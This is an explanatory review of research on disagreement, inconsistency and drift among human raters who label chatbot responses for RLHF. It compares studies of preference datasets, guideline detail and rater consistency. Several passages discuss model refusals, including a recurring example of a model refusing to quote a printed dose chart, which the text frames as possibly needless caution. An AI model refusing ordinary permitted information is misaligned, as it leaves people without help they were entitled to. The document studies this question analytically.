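*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed breakdown of disagreement in chatbot preferences. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual raters' labels for two datasets that had been published only with the labels combined. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness. The published version of HelpSteer2 left out the items with the most disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored.

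A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater either had only a slight preference or called it a tie. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Chance-corrected agreement (a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses) was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

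The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
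| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. In the length category, for example, one response took 356 words to answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and the other took 53, and reasonable people can prefer either response.

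The table is weaker evidence about the guidelines because it sorts pairs by how the responses differ and has no category for instructions that failed to settle the choice. If the guideline had told raters to prefer short answers to casual questions, most of them might have chosen the 53-word answer whatever their own taste, so the same disagreement can reflect both a difference of taste and a gap in the guideline. The table also has no category for careless clicks. Its "errors" category covers errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a sensible explanation for a disagreement, even one caused by a misclick. The samples were small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and when three of them coded 50 more from each, their kappa was just under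 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect this disagreement. Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when raters are divided and very different scores when they agree. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, once with only the majority's label and once with every individual label. They then checked whether a small gap between the scores identified pairs on which raters had significantly diverged. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair on which raters diverged has a smaller gap than one on which raters agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

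The standard models did slightly worse than guessing at recognizing diverging pairs, those on which raters disagreed. On MultiPref, AUROC was 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, and on HelpSteer2 it was 0.482 and 0.489. Two larger reward models from other developers scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. AI graders were no better. One picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of those on which raters agreed.

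Disagreement can be predicted to some extent. When the researchers trained a reward model to estimate how much opinions of a response would vary, along with its average score, AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref. The model still predicted which response raters preferred just as well. With an ordinary reward model, raters could split evenly on the dose chart while the model strongly favored one response. The policy would then learn to respond that way consistently, even though the raters had left the question open.

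### When principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how often a set of principles leaves the choice to the rater. They borrow the idea of discretion from legal theory, where Hart, Dworkin and others argued about what judges do when the law doesn't dictate an answer. For each pair of responses, they ask which one each principle favors, then sort the pairs into three groups.

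In a consensus, at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other. Their example uses the principles "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "refer to experts". If someone needs the emergency number, the principles favor "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number". In a conflict, at least two principles favor different responses. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, but "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert. In the remaining cases, which they call indifference, no principle favors either response, as with two equally correct ways of giving the capital of France.

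A rater who goes against a consensus is, in their terms, using discretion arbitrarily. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which this happens:

$$\text{arbitrariness} = P(\text{rater picks the disfavored response} \mid \text{consensus})$$

Conflicts show what raters care about more. The supremacy of principle $c$ over principle $c'$ is the share of their conflicts in which the rater sides with $c$:

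$$S(c, c') = P(\text{rater picks the response } c \text{ favors} \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ conflict})$$

In one of the paper's real examples, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asks whether it would help to understand how belief in God can be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade them. "Balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favored the first response, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favored the second. The rater chose the first, which counted as a win for "avoid harm" over "be helpful".

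Buyl and colleagues treated these wins like the results of chess games, calculating a rating for each principle and ranking the principles. Discretion discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order. A discrepancy of 0% means the rankings are identical, 100% means one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated rankings would average about 50%. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14% means about 30 pairs are in a different order.

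They applied this to two public datasets. One was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. The other was PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, which has separate labels for helpfulness, safety and overall preference. Neither came with a complete list of principles, so they used 21 from an earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI*. They used GPT-4o to label which response, if either, better followed each principle.

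Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and no principle took priority in every conflict. The human raters went against a consensus 28.9% of the time on HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, they gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech.

The researchers then trained reward models on the human labels and used those reward models to train language models. They measured each language model's priorities by showing it both responses and asking which was better. The table compares each set of priorities with the human raters' overall preferences.

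| Source of the choices | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | baseline | baseline |
| Raters, helpfulness only | – | 20.0% | – | 25.6% |
| Raters, safety only | – | 14.0% | – | 32.1% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
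| Llama-3 before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models trained for the study differed from the human priorities by 14–21%, and the language models trained with them differed by 44–71%. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer human discretion to a language model. They compare current practice to a "kangaroo court" in which annotators have unchecked power, and call for datasets that record the reasons for discretionary choices.

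### How much of it is arbitrary?

The raters never saw the 21 principles, so those who went against them may only have been following other criteria. Sometimes their instructions required it. For example, raters judging helpfulness for PKU-SafeRLHF were told to consider only quality, clarity and relevance. A rater who therefore chose a clear, relevant answer that was also harmful was following the instructions, but the study counted the choice as arbitrary if there was a consensus among the principles against it.

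The HH-RLHF raters chose the more harmful response, so the "preferred" response in the data is the one they passed over. If both responses were harmless, that choice might have had little to do with any principle. Buyl and colleagues also treat each dataset's raters as a single annotator, so two groups that each applied a clear but different reading of the task would look like one person contradicting himself.

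The figures depend just as much on GPT-4o's judgments. Its arbitrariness is below 1% because it is compared with itself, so the human figures partly measure disagreement with GPT-4o. In one example, a user says that some people will always be rich and some poor. GPT-4o judged that five principles, including human equality and human rights, favored a response about inequality of opportunity. The only principle it judged to favor the other response, which asked whether social hierarchy is really natural, was "avoid professional advice", though neither response gives professional advice in any ordinary sense. Without that doubtful judgment, the pair would have been a consensus instead of a conflict.

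Mistakes of this kind can also create a false consensus, if GPT-4o labels a principle relevant when none is. But if raters always followed a real consensus and split evenly on false ones, about 58% of the consensus pairs would have to be false to explain all of the 28.9% arbitrariness. A combination of judging errors, rater errors and different instructions seems more likely, in unknown proportions.

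The study also misses the kind of gap in the dose-chart example. One of its principles is that the AI should not act as if it is giving official professional advice. GPT-4o would have to decide whether quoting a chart breaks that principle, and the study would record its decision as what the principle favors, leaving the ambiguity unmeasured. The 15–20% figure therefore counts only conflicts between principles, for one list of principles and one judge, and not all the cases in which a rater has to guess.

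The finding about RLHF is weaker than it looks, because the language models were about as far from the human priorities before training as after it. Llama-3's discrepancy on HH-RLHF went from 69.0% to 71.2%, and Mistral's from 39.1% to 43.9%, with standard errors of roughly four to eight points, so there is no good evidence that training moved the models toward the raters or away from them. Llama-3 also disagreed with the HH-RLHF consensus about two-thirds of the time, while random answers would have disagreed half the time, so something may have been wrong with how it answered the question.

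More fundamentally, RLHF trains a model to write responses that score well, but the researchers tested which of two existing responses it picked. A model might learn to write what raters like without getting better at choosing between other models' answers. The reward-model result is more convincing because reward models are built to score responses. The reward models' priorities were closer to the raters' overall preferences than the raters' own safety labels were, so the reward models learned much of what the raters were following, whether or not it was arbitrary.

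### A test for the missing reason

None of these studies varied whether raters knew the reason for a rule, so none can show how much disagreement comes from leaving the reason out. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning raters to four groups and giving each group the medical rule. The first group would get only the rule. The second would also be told that the rule exists to prevent wrong doses, and the third that it exists to stop the model from posing as a doctor. The fourth would get the rule plus text of the same length that gives no reason, in case longer instructions make people pay more attention. Each person should be in only one group, because raters can't forget a reason once they have read it.

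All four groups would label the same mixture of ordinary cases and edge cases. The researchers would have to choose the edge cases in advance, because selecting the items that raters disagreed on would also include careless mistakes and ambiguous prompts. The people who wrote the guideline should also record their intended answers beforehand. Ordinary cases, on which both purposes lead to the same label, would show how often raters make mistakes. Some items should appear twice to show how often raters contradict themselves.

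If raters disagree because the rule doesn't give its reason, those who see only the rule should split on whether to quote the dose chart. Raters told that the rule is meant to prevent wrong doses should mostly decline, and those told that it is meant to prevent posing as a doctor should mostly quote the chart. If all three groups split in the same way, the disagreement more likely comes from the raters' values or something unclear in the parent's question.

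This would take far more raters per item than most projects use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of raters who decline on a single item, a study would need about 80 raters in each group. MultiPref had four raters per pair, while DICES came closer with 123 per conversation. A study could use fewer raters per item if it combined results from many edge cases.

Raters given only the rule might nearly all make the same cautious guess, and measuring agreement alone would not reveal that they were guessing. The experiment could, because raters who also learned that the rule is about posing as a doctor should be more likely to favor quoting the chart.

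## How raters' labels change over time

An experiment like that could be over in a few days, but even a small labeling contract can run for six weeks. A rater who declined to quote the dose chart in the first week may quote it in the fifth.

A rater's later labels may differ from the earlier ones for several reasons. The rater may have seen the same pair twice and contradicted the first label. The later pair may have been only similar, say a chart for cough syrup instead of fever medicine, and the rater treated the two differently even though the rule gives no reason to. The whole team may have adopted a new reading of the rule, perhaps after a reviewer's comment. Or the company may have rewritten the rule in the third week, so that the old and new labels apply different criteria. People call all of these drift, but each has to be measured separately.

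### Detecting each kind of change

A company can check whether raters contradict themselves by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), suggest making repeats 5–8% of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the answer. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one rater's consistency. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

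Researchers can also test raters at the start and end of a project. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters identified techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after the main labeling job. A text could contain several techniques, so the researchers compared sets of labels and gave credit for partial overlap. A rater who marked flattery and threats the first time but only flattery the second time would count as partly consistent.

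Self-agreement also helps in interpreting disagreement between raters. Raters who held the same views and differed only through random slips would match one another about as often as they repeat their own choices. If they repeat their own choice on 82% of repeated pairs but match one another on only 73%, the nine-point gap probably reflects real differences between them. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, credits Abercrombie and colleagues with the point that self-agreement separates inconsistency from real variation, and notes that researchers measure it far less often than agreement between people.

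Similar items are harder to handle because someone has to decide which ones are similar enough to deserve the same label. One researcher may consider a dose chart for a child equivalent to one for an adult, while another may see an important difference.

The team's shared reading of a guideline can shift without changing the agreement scores. If 80% of raters quote the chart in March and 20% quote it in June, two raters picked at random agree 68% of the time in both months, although the majority has reversed. To detect the reversal, the company has to have raters label the same items at intervals and compare the labels themselves.

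When a company revises a guideline, it needs to record which version each label followed. It can then have raters relabel a sample of old items, with some raters using the old text and others the new. If they all used the new text, the company couldn't tell whether labels changed because of the revision or because the raters had changed.

### Learning what a category means

Some inconsistency arises because raters' idea of a category changes as they label. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. A labeler begins with a rough idea of a category, even one as ordinary as spam email, and refines it while deciding cases it didn't cover.

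In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) illustrates the problem with the question "Is this a Cat?" The first few items are easy, but then the labeler has to decide about lions, a poster of a cat and blogs. If lions count, some earlier rejections may have been wrong, and a labeler who cannot reopen finished items cannot correct them.

To see how common this was, the researchers had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so each changed about 37 labels. A chi-square test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction, found a significant imbalance for six of the nine. Carelessness alone should have moved about as many pages into the category as out of it. With 37 changes, a split of 27 to 10 would be unlikely to arise by chance and would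 suggest that the expert had moved the category's boundary.

Concept evolution and forgetting would each explain a lopsided split. An expert who forgot where they had drawn the boundary in the first session might have drawn it somewhere else later. The experts had no project manager or pay scheme influencing them toward a particular answer, so commercial raters' labels could be either more stable than theirs or less stable.

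The researchers also built a tool that let people sort items into groups within each category, name the groups, and move or merge them later. A labeler could group all the cat posters and later change their decision about the whole group. People who used the tool revised more of their labels and labeled more consistently than people with ordinary yes-or-no categories. More revision is expected under concept evolution, because the tool let people apply later decisions to earlier items.

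In a more extreme case, Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the exercise twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The scheme consisted only of the seven names, about as terse as a guideline can be. Kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. Shvets had invented the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the disagreement.

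In two of the myths, a later reading tended to go through much the same functions but start each one a step earlier or later. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, so it needs checking on other readers. A rater applying the medical rule might likewise keep the idea that responses range from general information to personal advice but move the point at which advice begins.

Time alone doesn't make people inconsistent, however. The sole annotator for *Correction as Annotation* (2026) analyzed the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same phrases recur. When some of these phrases came up again weeks or months later, the annotator had no record of the earlier decisions but chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and linked each word to the same governing word 100% of the time. Correcting existing analyses instead of writing each one from scratch may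 have helped. Still, consistency was much higher than with the myths, most likely because conventions for parsing Latin settle most cases, while nothing settles whether a goddess's visit is a "contact" or an "exchange".

Most items in a labeling project are probably more like the Latin, but the dose chart is more like the myths. So if a company picks items at random for raters to label again, high self-agreement may be weak evidence of how consistently they label edge cases.

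### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public RLHF datasets that others had collected. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of prompts, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Two prompts rated by the same person counted as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. The lower threshold was necessary because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. They called a similar pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's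 scores.

By this measure, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that typical raters are routinely inconsistent, not just a few unreliable ones.

These figures may not reflect change over time, because a rater can see two similar prompts minutes apart. Many of the conflicts may not be contradictions either, since a rater can correctly give 80 to a good answer and 40 to a poor answer to the same question. In PRISM, the paper lists 136 conflicts among 683 candidate pairs, a rate of 19.9%, which is far below the median rater's. The two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 conflicts, but the responses were also identical in only 65.

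A robustness check in the paper strengthens this doubt. With a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the researchers varied how similar two prompts had to be to be paired. The share of conflicts was 54.8% when prompts had to match perfectly and 54.0% when a similarity of 0.6 was enough. If raters were contradicting themselves about the same content, closer matches should have produced fewer conflicts. The rate barely changed, which suggests that most of the variation came from the responses, which the matching ignored. The median of 56.4% is close to these rates and may have the same explanation.

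The best evidence in PRISM is a set of 44 conflicts in which a rater gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 conflicts as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without having an opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. A chatbot that declines to say whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one rater scored the same such response 87 once and 54 another time.

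The dose chart would fall into that second group, since a rater could see the refusal as prudent one day and useless a few days later. But the 44 cases can't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also inferred the causes from the content, without asking the raters.

PluriHarms has different weaknesses. All 673 of its comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. In 106 of the 240 conflicts, the rater drew the distinction that the researchers thought raters should draw, scoring the prompt they considered worse more than 15 points above its partner.

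Three pairs of prompts were supposed to be equivalent, but 16.7% of ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to maximize its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That difference is hard to defend, but the average scores for the two prompts also differed by 15 points. The raters as a group apparently found the wording about alarms more sinister, and perhaps the prompts were not quite equivalent.

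Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here they used another measure of consistency, comparing how much a person's scores vary within a theme such as privacy with how much random selections of that person's scores vary. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Consistency may not fully explain this difference, because someone who gives nearly every prompt in a theme the top score will look both consistent and strict, while someone who separates mild prompts from serious ones will look inconsistent. The comparison with each rater's own scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

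Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative would pass checks of this kind even if the guideline meant something else. The students who systematically misused "neutral" in restaurant reviews made the same kind of consistent error.

### A project that declined batch by batch

If missing reasons cause drift, raters should gradually follow a guideline less closely when it gives rules and examples without reasons. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studied a project in which agreement between raters fell steadily. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After two rounds of training on 65 tweets, they labeled seven batches of 500.

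Their fairly detailed guideline defined each kind of sentiment, with six worked examples for each. It also gave a rule for the hardest boundary, between neutral and negative. A tweet that factually described a negative event was neutral, and one that used explicitly evaluative language was negative. The paper's summary of the guideline includes no reasons for the rules.

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The overall kappa of 0.76 counts as "excellent" on a common scale but doesn't show this decline.

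The guideline also lacked reasons in the first batch, when the students agreed almost perfectly, so the missing reasons can't explain the decline by themselves. They could still have contributed if the students were relying on their training discussions and gradually forgot them. For example, a tweet that says only "Third day without water" is neutral if the rule exists to separate news from opinion, but probably negative if the dataset is meant to find complaints. A student who remembered the purpose could have worked out the label again in May.

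Abdulmumin and colleagues favor fatigue and scheduling. Their strongest predictor of agreement was how close together the three students had labeled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

A delay between two people's labels can't itself change how either of them reads a tweet, so it must be a proxy for something else. The researchers suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. The software didn't show the students one another's labels, but three students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and talking. In that case, the 0.98 would partly reflect their discussions, and the later batches would better show how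 much the students agreed on their own. The average gap also grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, so the pattern in the table partly reflects the fact that later batches went worse.

The university calendar fits the scheduling explanation. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a quarter, when many tests and deadlines fall, and the seventh stretched over a month toward the end of the semester.

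The evidence for fatigue is less persuasive. The researchers looked for "autopilot", in which a tired rater gives the same label repeatedly. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But if the tweets came in random order with the final dataset's mix of labels, even an alert rater would produce runs averaging about 1.6. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for much of the rise. Speed doesn't explain the decline either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and they worked no faster on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

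Agreement also depended little on a tweet's length or on how clearly software identified it as Setswana. The researchers infer that the later tweets weren't harder to label, but neither measure would detect irony, which the researchers name as a source of confusion between negative and neutral.

Tired raters should make more mistakes of every kind, while raters who have lost track of a rule's purpose should still agree on ordinary tweets and diverge on borderline ones. The paper is inconsistent about which happened. It reports in one place that confusion between negative and neutral intensified in later batches, and in another that this confusion was stable and disagreement grew across all pairs of labels. The students never relabeled the same tweets, so nobody can tell whether the students or the tweets changed.

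On balance, the evidence supports scheduling as an explanation more than raters not being given the reasons for the rules, but it comes from only three people and has no comparison group. The study shows that rules and worked examples don't guarantee stable agreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having raters relabel a few training items before each batch. The same design could test whether missing reasons matter if half of the raters also received the reasons for the rules.

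*Building a comprehensive syntactic and semantic corpus of Chinese clinical texts* (2016) reports a similar dip after training. Annotators' agreement on how medical terms relate to one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.77 to 0.84 over the last three rounds of training and fell back to 0.77 in production. Agreement on the terms themselves barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92. Fatigue would probably have lowered both, so judgments about relations, which are harder, seem to have depended more on recent training, although the production documents may also have contained harder relations.

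### Precedents and revisions

Raters who talk to one another can reuse earlier decisions about edge cases. Suppose a rater asks in the team's chat about the dose chart, and a supervisor replies that quoting a printed label is fine. The next time a chart comes up, anyone who saw the reply cites it. The reply has become a precedent. It works like a line in the guideline but exists only in the chat and in people's memories. Anthropic's Slack channel and the alignment meetings in Sofia could both have produced such precedents.

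Some teams write their decisions into the guideline. For *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), seven annotators met weekly to review disagreements about how news articles present time. They put two categories, momentum and cyclicity, under a broader one, continuity. They also stopped labeling quoted and indirect speech, because they couldn't agree whether the persuasion came from the journalist or the person quoted.

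Revisions like these leave a project with labels made under different rules, and some labels are easier to fix than others. A script can change every "momentum" to "continuity", but somebody has to reread the old articles to apply the rule about quotations. Labels are even harder to fix when priorities change. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions during the project, and if a rater had preferred a response because it was helpful, the label alone wouldn't show whether they would still choose it once truthfulness came first.

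A precedent that nobody writes down can disappear when people leave. Suppose all ten members of a team follow the supervisor's message and quote the chart. Four of them leave, and their replacements, who have only the written rule, split evenly. Eight raters now quote and two decline, so agreement between two random raters falls from 100% to 64%. No individual rater has changed their mind, so repeated items would not reveal the shift. This is an inference from how teams work, not a measured effect, but a company could check for it by comparing newcomers with long-serving raters on the same edge cases.

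The two newcomers who decline followed the rule as written, and nobody had told them about the message. The company might instead conclude that they are bad at the job. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) warns that screening workers or looking for poor work doesn't solve the problem when the guideline is incomplete or ambiguous.

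## Whether reasons, examples or more detailed rules make raters more consistent

If a company blames its guideline rather than its raters for inconsistent labels, it has to decide what to add. It could supplement "Do not give medical advice" with a reason, worked examples, narrower rules, or a file of previously decided cases.

Reasons, examples and more detailed rules could each make raters agree more without making their labels correct, meaning the labels that the guideline's authors intended. If nine in ten raters prefer the refusal in the dose-chart pair but the guideline's authors wanted the model to quote the chart, two random raters agree 82% of the time even though only 10% of the labels are correct. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) make the same point more generally in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, where they say that consistency is necessary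 for labels to be valid but not sufficient.

### Four additions to one rule

The company might add this reason: "The model cannot examine anyone, and a wrong dose can seriously harm a child." A rater will then probably prefer the refusal, and can apply the same reason to cases nobody foresaw. But a rater can also use the reason to argue against refusing. A parent who gets no answer may guess, so quoting the chart could be the best way to prevent a wrong dose.

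Worked examples of ordinary cases, such as a response that names a drug for chest pain, don't help raters judge the dose chart. An example closer to the boundary might be a response that correctly quotes the storage instructions on a medicine's label, which the guideline allows. The rater still has to work out why it is allowed. If it's because the model was only quoting, the dose chart is allowed too, but if it's because storage instructions are unlikely to hurt anyone, the rater still doesn't know whether quoting doses is allowed.

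Sub-rules divide the broad rule into narrow ones. For example, the model must not name a drug for a user's symptoms, must not state a dose for a particular person, and may quote published information word for word. Raters can apply these without thinking about their purpose, so their labels should be similar on the cases the authors foresaw. But the dose chart falls under both the ban on individual doses and the permission to quote, so the authors must also say which takes priority. Some developers split rules into yes-or-no statements, which a later section covers.

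A file of decided cases grows during the work. It might record that the model may quote the maximum adult dose printed on a box of painkillers, but may not tell a user how many sleeping tablets to give an elderly relative. A rater looks up the decisions closest to the new case and follows them, so the cases used can differ for each item, while worked examples are the same for everyone. The dose chart resembles both cases, because the number is printed on the packaging and the dose is for a particular person in the user's care. A mistaken early decision will also spread to every later case that raters consider similar.

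### Has anyone tested a rule with and without its reason?

A search of the research literature found no experiment that gave raters the same rule with and without its rationale, for RLHF or any other kind of labeling, though one may exist. The gap isn't surprising, since Klie and colleagues, who reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, note that few works have thoroughly measured the effects of any quality-control method. A later section describes a parallel comparison on language models. For human raters, the nearest evidence comes from experiments that changed something other than the rationale.

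In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for sponsored content on social media, some with the help of ChatGPT's explanations of the posts. Those who saw explanations agreed more on every measure, and agreement rose even among the least reliable annotators. But the explanations were about the posts, not about why sponsored content was being labeled. Such explanations can also lead annotators to make the same mistake by drawing their attention to the same clue.

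*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reviews two earlier studies that asked raters to give their own reasons. Chang, Amershi and Kamar found that requiring crowdworkers to justify their labels did not by itself make them more accurate. In the other study, workers justified their answers, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsidered. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on extra labels improved it more.

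### Longer guidelines

The strongest evidence for detailed guidelines comes from an experiment on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition, and the third answered the same question as the second using detailed guidelines.

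Annotators given the short definition agreed 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.15), about as often as those who gave their personal opinion (73.9%, kappa 0.20). Annotators given the detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.78). The first two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them, so Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction tend to apply their own views. The short definition, which resembles a terse guideline, apparently did almost nothing to make annotators more consistent.

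The experiment compared whole guidelines, so it can't show which parts of the detailed one affected agreement. Röttger and colleagues recommend that guidelines include clear instructions, explanations and examples, but they didn't test these separately. They also measured whether raters agreed, not whether their labels were correct.

An older experiment measured both and found no clear benefit from detail. In a lawsuit, lawyers may have to search thousands of documents for relevant ones, and a senior lawyer decides what counts as relevant. In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) had two high school interns judge the relevance of documents to a topic about destroying or keeping evidence. For some documents, they had only a one-sentence description of the topic. For others, they also had five pages of criteria and sample phrases, which the senior lawyer had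 written after dozens of hours of discussing the topic with research teams. At the end, the interns reviewed batches of both kinds together. The table gives kappa for each comparison.

| Comparison | One sentence | Five pages | One sentence, joint review | Five pages, joint review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| First student and the lawyer | 0.454 | 0.555 | 0.677 | 0.665 |
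| Second student and the lawyer | 0.710 | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

The five pages of instructions barely changed how often the students agreed with each other. One student moved closer to the lawyer's decisions and the other moved further away, but neither change was statistically significant. Webber chose a sample large enough to detect a kappa difference of about 0.23, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit. He suggests that the lawyer may have been unable to put the idea of relevance into writing, or that people can't keep so many instructions in mind.

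Joint review made the students agree almost perfectly with each other, but their agreement with the lawyer stayed below 0.7. The first student improved and the second hardly changed, perhaps because one moved toward the other's reading, as Webber suggests. If the less accurate student had been more persuasive, the same review could have raised their agreement and made the labels worse.

The results of these two experiments may differ because of the items being labeled. A detailed hate-speech guideline can settle a question that comes up in many posts, such as whether an insult aimed at one person counts. Webber mostly used documents whose original labels someone had appealed, so they were probably difficult in ways that the five pages didn't cover. This is a guess, and two students are too few to represent raters in general.

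A much larger experiment on images also found that more text didn't help. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 annotators outline medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Annotators received minimal text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The researchers measured correctness by comparing the outlines with high-quality reference annotations.

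The longer text alone made no significant difference, although professional annotators surveyed by the same researchers had expected longer text to help. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, where an outline scored zero against the reference, at all five labeling providers, by a median of 34%. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with minimal text. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Professionals' odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers, a larger difference than the instructions made.

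*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tracked agreement as the guidelines were revised. Its annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.018 on the first set of texts. It rose after annotators had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, then rose more sharply, to 0.454, once the guidelines defined which content counted as controversial. Narrowing the rule may have helped more than making annotators explain their labels, but they were also gaining practice and labeling new texts each time.

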